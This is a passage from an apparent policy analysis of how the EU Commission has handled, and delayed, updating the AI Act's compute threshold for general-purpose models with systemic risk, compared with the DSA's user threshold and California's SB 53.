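| Create a rapid and reliable way to contest the presumption | A published procedure, with deadlines | An answer comes sooner, but the duties apply until then |
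| Explore thresholds based on other factors, such as capabilities | A delegated act to add a benchmark score, probably a new law to replace compute | A low score supports a rebuttal |
| State as an enforcement priority that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier | A public statement | The model stays in the tier, with few risks left to assess |

Setting enforcement priorities would be the quickest remedy and the easiest to reverse. It would also bypass Parliament and the Council, and for a model far behind the leaders it would have nearly the same effect as removal from the systemic-risk tier. The eight negotiators who complained in March 2025 about a narrow reading of systemic risk would probably have objected to this more than to a higher threshold.

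According to Bertuzzi, Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already has a rebuttal mechanism, so the drafters' phrase "rapid and reliable" better describes what was missing. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a provider, and a procedure that takes a year is of little use if the provider's model will be obsolete by then.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by several large technology companies, wanted a change for a different reason. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called the threshold an imprecise proxy for risk and asked for it to match, as far as possible, the thresholds for frontier models elsewhere. That would have meant an increase, since California's law on frontier models, which followed in September 2025, uses 10^26. But Partnership on AI asked for the change in future versions of the code, which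 is voluntary and cannot alter a number in the Act.

### The case for keeping or lowering the threshold

In the summer of 2025, Henry Papadatos, who had contributed feedback to the code, wrote in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* that the 10^25 threshold captured all the frontier models of the day. He added that the threshold could be adapted as the technology evolved, so he was not opposing a later change. But his observation counts against raising it to 10^26 then. The drafters named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as typical models for the tier, and of these only Claude Opus 4 may have exceeded 10^26.

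Supporters of a lower threshold argue that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so raising the threshold would leave even more capable models outside the presumption. Hacker's proposal of 10^24 would have covered more of them. The Act's definition gives this argument little support because it compares models with the most advanced current ones.

A threshold below the frontier also leaves a margin for error, since compute estimates are imprecise and some models turn out more capable than their compute would suggest. Wrongly leaving out a model can also be harder to correct than wrongly including one. A provider whose model is wrongly included pays for evaluations and paperwork, but it can contest the classification. If the Commission leaves out an open model that proves dangerous, designating it later cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

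The existing right of rebuttal is therefore a reason not to rush to change the threshold, because it offers relief to a provider whose model lags behind the most advanced ones without changing the rule for everyone. But the provider has to argue its case before the model exists and comply in full while it waits for a decision. Anyone who cites rebuttal as a reason to keep the 10^25 threshold should therefore want the faster mechanism that the drafters requested.

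It is less clear which side the argument from predictability supports. A company that plans a training run in 2026 for release in 2027 benefits from a stable threshold. Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, a Brussels economics think tank, said in an interview in the Taiwanese outlet udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* that uncertainty, including about compliance standards, is a far more serious problem for companies than regulation itself. He also warned that loosening the Act would weaken it without helping Europe catch up with the United States. He was speaking about the EU's simplification drive in general and did not address the threshold.

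His colleague Bertin Martens did address it in the same September 2026 article. He expected hundreds of models to pass 10^25 within a few years, saw no sign of how the AI Office would supervise them, and concluded that the EU must re-examine a standard it set three years earlier. He also observed that some of Europe's best start-ups now train their models in the United States, partly to avoid legal uncertainty. Training there does not avoid the threshold, because the Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever its provider trained it.

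A fixed threshold is not very predictable if everyone expects it to change, so a published schedule for revisiting it would serve companies better. The drafters suggested something similar for the code, with reviews at regular intervals such as every two years. Two years would be too long for the threshold if training compute keeps growing fivefold annually, but a shorter interval would work.

The case for waiting to raise the threshold was good in mid-2025, when it covered about as many providers as the drafters had planned for and raising it to 10^26 would have exempted most of the leading models from the presumption. The case was much weaker by late 2026. Forecasts put dozens of models above 10^25 by then, most of them no longer near the frontier, and perhaps two dozen above 10^26.

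### What the Commission did

The first sign that the Commission planned to update the threshold came in July 2025, when Bertuzzi reported that it would brief member states on the plan at the next meeting of the AI Board, where their representatives coordinate on the Act, on 18 September. He wrote seven weeks before the meeting, so his article is evidence that the Commission intended to give the briefing but not that it did. The Commission also preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. This made sense procedurally, because it could change the threshold by itself, while simplification required Parliament and the Council to legislate. Parliament and the Council did not change the threshold when they passed the Digital Omnibus in the summer of 2026.

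In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre published the outside studies on classifying models. In them, Erben and colleagues, whom the Commission had commissioned, recommended a threshold of 10^26 based on the state of the art.

In early February 2026 the Commission listed its priorities for secondary legislation under the AI Act that year. The public account is third-hand, from LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an MLex article about an internal note. The first priority was an implementing act on procedures for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines and procedural safeguards. A review of the compute threshold was also on the list. The Commission "de-prioritised" the systemic-risk criteria, along with energy reporting and codes of practice, though it was unclear whether that ruled out adopting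 them in 2026.

France had asked, with good reason, for the threshold and the criteria to be updated together. If the threshold rises, the Commission may need to rely more on the Annex XIII criteria to designate dangerous models that the presumption no longer covers. Those criteria still don't specify how to count business users or test autonomy. Reviewing the threshold while shelving the criteria would weaken the main way of bringing models into the systemic-risk tier without fixing the alternative.

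The Commission's power to fine providers would begin on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have had to start drafting a new threshold within a week or so of drawing up the list to have it in force by then on the usual six-month timetable, and a review comes before drafting.

On 9 April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Between July 2025 and April 2026, MLex first described a plan to update the threshold, then a review, then no commitment. These descriptions are the news service's wording, not the Commission's, so they may overstate the Commission's retreat, but they do not suggest that a decision was getting closer.

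The Commission had not changed the threshold when its enforcement powers began in August. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the Act's ability to keep up with the technology. She pointed to rules that cover a model's whole life cycle and to the advice of the 60-member scientific panel, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Arab48 reports no remark from her about the threshold, but she was answering concerns about AI systems that escape control, so little can be inferred from the omission.

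The European Commission's online text of Article 51 still gave the threshold as 10^25 in late November 2026. The page uses the consolidated law of 27 July, so it might lag behind a later amendment. But Parliament and the Council would normally have at least three months to object to a new threshold before it took effect, and the Commission would usually consult the public on a draft first. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft, opened a consultation or announced a date.

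### Why the Commission has waited

None of the available documents gives the Commission's reason for leaving the threshold unchanged. They show only that the Commission wanted to keep the question separate from simplification, which explains its choice of procedure but not the delay, and that it put enforcement procedures at the top of its list for 2026. Any fuller explanation is conjecture, though some explanations are better supported than others.

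A shortage of staff is the most plausible explanation. The AI Office had to prepare for enforcement with a few dozen people on compliance and safety, and a delegated act needs technical evidence, legal drafting and consultation with 27 governments. In July 2025 the safety chapter's drafters wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to scan the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit to do it and for the safety unit to grow to 100 people. Reviewing the threshold is work that a foresight unit would do and that officials with urgent deadlines would postpone.

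The Commission may also have waited for better evidence. Providers began notifying it of their models in August 2025, which gave it figures that no outsider has. The scientific panel started work only in June 2026, and Virkkunen's emphasis on the panel fits this explanation. But the Act doesn't require the Commission to wait for the panel, and the outside studies were ready eight months earlier.

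Commission officials may not have agreed on a number, though there is no direct evidence of such a disagreement. An increase to 10^26 would satisfy Microsoft and match the outside experts' advice, but on current forecasts that threshold would cover too many models again within about a year. A larger increase would last longer but would at first exempt most known models from the presumption. Officials who expect criticism for either choice have a reason to delay.

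Politics could have contributed in the second half of 2026. After the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer, a higher threshold would have looked like a concession to the companies the AI Office was questioning. That impression would have been partly wrong, because the two companies' newest models would probably have stayed above 10^26, and the change would mainly have helped firms with older or weaker models. This explanation also covers only the months since July, when France's original deadline was already almost a year past.

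## Accountability and speed in dividing the decision

Parliament and the Council decided in the AI Act that the most capable models need stricter rules, and they left the Commission to keep the compute threshold up to date. The case for dividing the work this way has four premises:

1. AI changes faster than the EU can legislate.
2. The compute threshold is a technical setting, because the legislature has already made the political choice.
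3. The Commission knows more about AI models than Parliament and the Council do.
4. The Commission remains answerable, because either institution can object to a new threshold or revoke the power to set one.

If all four are true, the EU gains speed and gives up little democratic control. The argument depends most on speed, because if an ordinary law could change the threshold just as quickly, there would be little reason to let the Commission do it.

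### How long a new law takes

The AI Act took 39 months from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to its entry into force in August 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, it would grow almost 200-fold in that time. A delegated act takes six to nine months from first draft to taking effect, and compute would grow two- or threefold in that time at the same rate.

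The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, shows that the EU can amend the Act much faster than it wrote it. A Council note dates the proposal to 19 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists the steps taken the following spring. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports Parliament's final vote, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the last two dates in the process.

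| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the law |
| 13 March 2026 | The Council agrees its negotiating position |
| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position |
| 7 May 2026 | The negotiators reach a provisional deal |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | The Official Journal publishes it |
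| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |

The procedure took 250 days, a little over eight months. A fair comparison with a delegated act starts when the Commission adopts its text, because both kinds of measure need drafting and consultation beforehand. From that point, a delegated act takes three months, or six if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period, so it would have saved between two and five months.

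The Commission has had the power to change the compute threshold since 1 August 2024. By late November 2026, almost 28 months later, it had not used that power. The legislature took about a third of that time to pass the Omnibus.

A defender of the Commission could fairly measure the delay from a later date. It is almost 16 months if counted from August 2025, when the duties on providers began, and more than nine months if counted from early February 2026, when the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities. Even the shorter period is longer than the Omnibus took from proposal to entry into force.

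### Why the Omnibus was fast

The Omnibus had a deadline because the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The Council's statement on the final vote, in *Artificial Intelligence* by EEAS (the EU's diplomatic service), says that both institutions therefore treated the new dates for these rules with "utmost priority". Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) also reports that both wanted to finish before 2 August. They finished six days before that date.

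Nothing comparable happens on any particular day if the threshold stays at 10^25. More models cross it each month and a few more companies have to file notifications, but no large group of firms suddenly faces rules it can't follow. Political priority therefore seems to explain the difference better than procedure does. The legislature hurried through its slower procedure because delay had visible consequences, while the Commission had no deadline for using its quicker one.

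The Omnibus's quick passage doesn't show that the EU could amend the threshold by legislation whenever it wanted. The law may also have been unusually easy to agree on. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls its changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly bought itself time. Postponing duties that neither companies nor authorities were ready for is easier than agreeing on which AI developers should be supervised. But according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Omnibus also added new prohibitions and stronger enforcement tools, and a law containing those is not much simpler than a change to one number.

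The Omnibus did not change Article 51. In the final text, the European Parliament and Council amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, and they also left the Annex XIII criteria for designation unchanged. They had the opportunity to change both, and they were willing to go beyond what the Commission had asked for. They added a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which was not among the measures the Commission had announced in its proposal.

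They also reopened Article 97, which governs the Commission's delegated powers, and restated the power over the threshold without adding a deadline for using it. The same law does set a deadline for AI in machinery, where the Commission must adopt delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council gave themselves only two months to object to those acts, extendable by two, instead of the AI Act's three months, extendable by three.

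The legislators may have been content with the Commission's timing, or glad to leave a contentious number to someone else. Either way, delegation may have slowed the change it was meant to speed up. Because the Commission could amend the threshold by itself, it preferred to keep the subject out of the simplification package, which advanced while the threshold amendment did not.

The best reply is that a delegated power is worth having even in years when the Commission doesn't use it. If researchers discovered a training method that made models trained with 10^24 FLOP as dangerous as those trained with 10^26, the Commission could adopt a new threshold at once, and it could take effect within weeks if Parliament and the Council both said they would not object. But keeping the threshold in line with the state of the art is routine work, and the power does little to guarantee that this happens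 quickly, because the Commission has no deadline for using it.

### How much risk a higher threshold leaves unsupervised

Amendments described as technical can have substantial effects. In the explanation it sent to the European Parliament and Council with the Omnibus proposal, the Commission called the amendments "technical in nature" and gave this as a reason for not preparing an impact assessment. The eventual law postponed many of the high-risk rules by 16 months, so people would wait longer for protections that the legislature had promised them.

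The compute threshold has a similar effect, because it determines which companies must look for systemic risks in their models. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that each of the Act's risk levels for AI systems, such as hiring tools, results from weighing possible harm against the system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They describe leaving the lowest level unregulated as a form of "risk acceptance", since the legislature has judged that the burden of rules would outweigh their benefits. They also regard the choice of method for measuring risk as political. They do not discuss the tier for general-purpose models, but their reasoning also applies to it, since a model below the threshold still poses some risk that lawmakers have decided to tolerate.

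Take the forecast by Kumar and Manning that 77 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 and 24 of them would exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold would free 53 models from the presumption. Suppose each of these has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^53 ≈ 5%.

A company looking at its own model sees a risk of 0.1%, while the public faces the risk from all 53 models. Gasiola and colleagues warn that the same technology can look safe when risk is measured as the chance of harm per use, but dangerous when it is measured as the chance that at least one use causes harm during the year.

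Raising the threshold would not necessarily make people less safe, because the AI Office could give more attention to the models that remain above it. In the following example, the model counts come from the forecast and all other figures are invented. Each of the 24 largest models has a 1% yearly chance of an incident, and supervision prevents some of the incidents.

| | Threshold at 10^25 | Threshold at 10^26 |
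|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents before supervision, 24 largest models | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Expected incidents before supervision, 53 other models | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Share prevented among the 24 | 40% | 60% |
| Share prevented among the 53 | 40% | 0% |
| **Expected incidents that remain** | **0.176** | **0.149** |

In this case the higher threshold reduces the total risk. If the extra attention raised the share prevented among the largest models to only 45%, the total risk would rise to 0.185. At about 49%, it would stay the same.

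The threshold is technical to the extent that better evidence could settle how much supervision achieves and for which models. But the example treats all incidents as alike. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act generally addresses how severe a harm could be before how probable it is. On that approach, a small chance that a lagging model would help someone build a biological weapon could justify keeping it under supervision, even if ending supervision would reduce the average number of incidents. Ending supervision also saves developers the cost of compliance while leaving the public with most of the additional risk.

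Supporters of the split can answer that Parliament and the Council made these choices when they defined the tier by reference to the most advanced models, so the Commission only has to find the number that fits. This is convincing for a choice between 9 × 10^25 and 1.1 × 10^26, but much less so for a choice between covering five companies and covering fifty, which the definition leaves open. Whoever makes that choice also decides how much risk the EU will leave to the developers' own judgement.

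### What the Commission knows

The Commission has information that Parliament and the Council lack. It receives this from providers' notifications and the scientific panel, and since August 2026 it has also had the power to inspect models itself, a power Stan described. Arab48 reported that in October the Commission was also reviewing companies' answers to its first requests for information.

Much of this information is not directly relevant to where the threshold should be set. According to Mondaq, formal requests under Article 91 are for information needed to show that a provider complies with its duties. Details of how a company protects its model from theft help with enforcement, but not with judging whether 10^25 FLOP still marks the frontier.

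The notifications are more relevant, but they don't cover models below the threshold. The Commission therefore learns a good deal about large models that turned out weak, which are a reason to raise the threshold. It gets very little information about small models that turned out strong, even though these are a reason to lower the threshold or designate such models individually. The AI Office can ask for documentation on smaller models, but it first has to suspect that they are worth asking about.

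If the Commission raised the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, it would stop receiving notifications for new models trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and would find it harder to notice later that it had set the threshold too high. It could reduce this risk by asking providers of models between the two thresholds to keep reporting their compute voluntarily.

Even if the Commission is much better informed than Parliament and the Council, it could advise them and leave the decision to them, as economists advise finance ministers. The usual objection is that some of the evidence is confidential. A company may trust the AI Office with its training figures but object to showing them to 720 members of Parliament and the staff of 27 governments.

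Parliament and the Council don't need figures for individual companies. A table could show how many notified models fall between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP, how many fall between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26, and how each group performs on standard tests. It would reveal few secrets and let outsiders judge a proposed threshold. The Commission has published nothing like this, and apparently not even the list that Article 52(6) requires. Until it publishes such data, its knowledge makes it harder to hold to account, because Parliament and the Council cannot see the evidence for the decision they are supposed to check.

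### Adjusting the rule and enforcing it

The Commission also enforces the rule it adjusts, which is an advantage because the officials who read the notifications and rebuttals are the first to notice when the threshold captures the wrong models. A separate body would have to learn of the problem from them.

But the answer also affects those officials' own workload. If all 77 models in the forecast came onto the EU market, each of the 36 people Stan counted in the evaluation unit would be responsible for about two. With a threshold of 10^26, there would be three people for every two models. Overstretched officials might come to see a higher threshold as good policy partly because it makes their work possible. A legislature can sensibly consider limited capacity when deciding how many companies to supervise, but doing so is awkward for the Commission, which is supposed to be measuring the state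 of the art.

Investigations create a second difficulty. Suppose the Commission is examining whether a developer broke its safety duties with a model trained on 4 × 10^25 FLOP while also drafting an act to raise the threshold to 10^26. The developer could hint that it would cooperate more readily if the new threshold came soon. Even without such a hint, competitors might suspect a bargain. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the new threshold would not excuse earlier breaches. Still, the Commission could defend its decision more easily if it had followed a public recommendation from the scientific panel.

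EU law often has the Commission both enforce rules and adjust the threshold that determines who they apply to. For example, the Commission enforces the rules for very large online platforms and adjusts the number of users that defines them. This has attracted little suspicion, probably because the law leaves the Commission almost no choice of number.

### What Parliament and the Council can do about it

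Parliament and the Council can reject a new threshold but cannot rewrite it. The Commission can therefore choose the threshold it likes best among those the other two will accept, an advantage political scientists call agenda-setting power.

Suppose that a majority in Parliament thinks the right threshold is 3 × 10^25 and judges other figures by how many times too high or too low they are. The current threshold of 10^25 is too low by a factor of three, so the majority would accept any increase that is too high by less than a factor of three, up to just under 9 × 10^25. A Commission that wanted 10^26 could therefore get close to it, although the majority would have preferred 3 × 10^25.

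Delay strengthens the Commission's position because the more outdated the threshold becomes, the worse a replacement Parliament has reason to tolerate. Suppose that two years later the frontier has moved and the same majority now wants 3 × 10^26, but the legal threshold is still 10^25. The existing number is 30 times too low, so the majority would accept anything less than 30 times too high. The upper limit is now 9 × 10^27, which is higher than any known training run.

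In practice, Parliament could reject an act and expect the Commission to come back with a better one, and its members can say what they want during drafting. If Kaeding and Stack are right that the Commission anticipates objections, the threat of a veto restrains it even though Parliament hardly ever vetoes an act.

However, the possibility of a veto can deter the Commission only from acting, and it may even encourage the Commission to wait. If the Commission expects some members to call 10^26 reckless and others to call it timid, choosing any new figure risks a public defeat, while leaving the threshold at 10^25 gives members no act to object to.

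If the Commission failed to act, revoking its power would make matters worse by removing the quickest way to change the old threshold. The Commission's first report on its use of the power is not due until late 2028. By contrast, Article 112(1) requires the Commission to assess every year whether to amend the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The Act requires no such yearly review of the threshold, although it is likely to go out of date faster than either list.

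The legislature has other means of pressure. Members of Parliament can question commissioners in public. Parliament and the Council can each ask the Commission to propose a law, and the Commission must give reasons if it refuses. Parliament and the Council can also change the threshold themselves whenever a bill amending the AI Act is before them, as one was for eight months in 2025 and 2026. These tools can work, but they take time and attention that delegation was supposed to save.

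### The Digital Services Act: a number tied to population

The Digital Services Act (DSA) also puts stricter duties on the largest online platforms, defined by a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, and lets the Commission adjust that threshold by delegated act. Under Article 33(2), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must adjust it when the EU's population has changed by at least 5% since 2020 or since the last adjustment. According to Legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the new threshold must equal 10% of the EU's population in the year of the adjustment, rounded to the nearest million.

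The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so the Commission must adjust the threshold if the population rises to about 470 million or falls to about 425 million. In 2025 it was around 450 million, within that range. If it reached 470 million, the new threshold would be 47 million, and the Commission could not choose a different number.

The legislature made the political choice in the DSA itself, by deciding that a platform reaching a tenth of the population is big enough to need special supervision. The Commission only has to calculate how many users that is. Platforms can predict the number years ahead, and Parliament has little reason to veto it. A dispute about whether an adjustment is necessary also seems unlikely, because Eurostat publishes the population figures.

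The drawback is that the Commission could not lower the user threshold to reach smaller platforms if they turned out to be just as harmful. Some of the uncertainty has also moved from the threshold to how users are counted. The DSA allows the Commission to set a counting method by delegated act, but the European Audiovisual Observatory said this might come later and pointed companies to a Commission Q&A in the meantime. How to count users later became the subject of the TikTok and Meta cases.

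The DSA also required the European Commission to report by 17 November 2025 on how Article 33 works in practice, including how platforms enter and leave the top category. The report (European Commission, 2025) is dated that day. The deadline produced a public document that Parliament could discuss, although deadlines are not always met, as Sweden's case over endocrine disruptors shows.

A similar formula for AI might set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. Nobody publishes official statistics on training runs, so the Commission would have to produce the figure its own rule depended on. The 5% trigger would not work either, because at fivefold growth a year, the largest run grows by 5% in about 11 days. A trigger set at fivefold growth would require a new threshold roughly once a year, which would be barely feasible under the delegated-act procedure.

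### California: an agency recommends and the legislature decides

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), from September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test makes the exact compute threshold matter somewhat less, because a small company whose large model performs poorly avoids most of the burden anyway.

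The Department of Technology, a state agency, must recommend each year whether and how to update these definitions, beginning by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It reports to the state legislature, which can adopt, change or ignore the recommendation. The state's Attorney General enforces the law, so the department would not reduce its own enforcement work by recommending a higher threshold.

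California had considered something closer to the EU's approach. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the compute threshold itself from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, mainly for other reasons.

SB 53 gives the legislature full control over the threshold and raises the question publicly every year, but it is slower. A bill that California's lawmakers pass in 2027 normally takes effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the recommendation that prompted it. If compute grew fivefold in that year, the recommended figure would already be a fifth of what it should be. The agency could allow for this by recommending a figure for the year ahead. The legislature could also do nothing, as the Commission has, but elected politicians would then be responsible for not following a public recommendation.

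| | AI Act, Article 51 | DSA, Article 33 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who changes the number | Commission | Commission | Legislature |
| What prompts a change | The Commission finds it necessary | Population changes by 5% | A yearly recommendation |
| Freedom to choose the figure | Wide | Almost none | Complete |
| Likely time for a change | Six to nine months | Similar, but rarely needed | About a year |
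| Predictability for companies | Low | High | Moderate |
| Legislature's control | Can block, cannot amend | Fixed the formula in advance | Can write any number |
| Protection against inaction | A duty without a date | A duty with a measurable trigger | A yearly public report |

On paper, the AI Act's arrangement is faster than California's and more flexible than the DSA's, which suits a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably. But it has no event that forces somebody to decide whether to change the threshold. The EU could add one and keep the delegated act by having the Commission publish a yearly assessment of whether 10^25 still reflects the state of the art, with the number of notified models in each size range and the scientific panel's opinion. The Commission already has to do something similar for prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and it could start these assessments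 voluntarily, without a new law.

If such a report concluded that the threshold was out of date, a government suing the Commission for inaction could use it as proof, which the government must now find for itself. This is a good reason for Parliament to request a report, but it may also discourage the Commission from producing one unasked.
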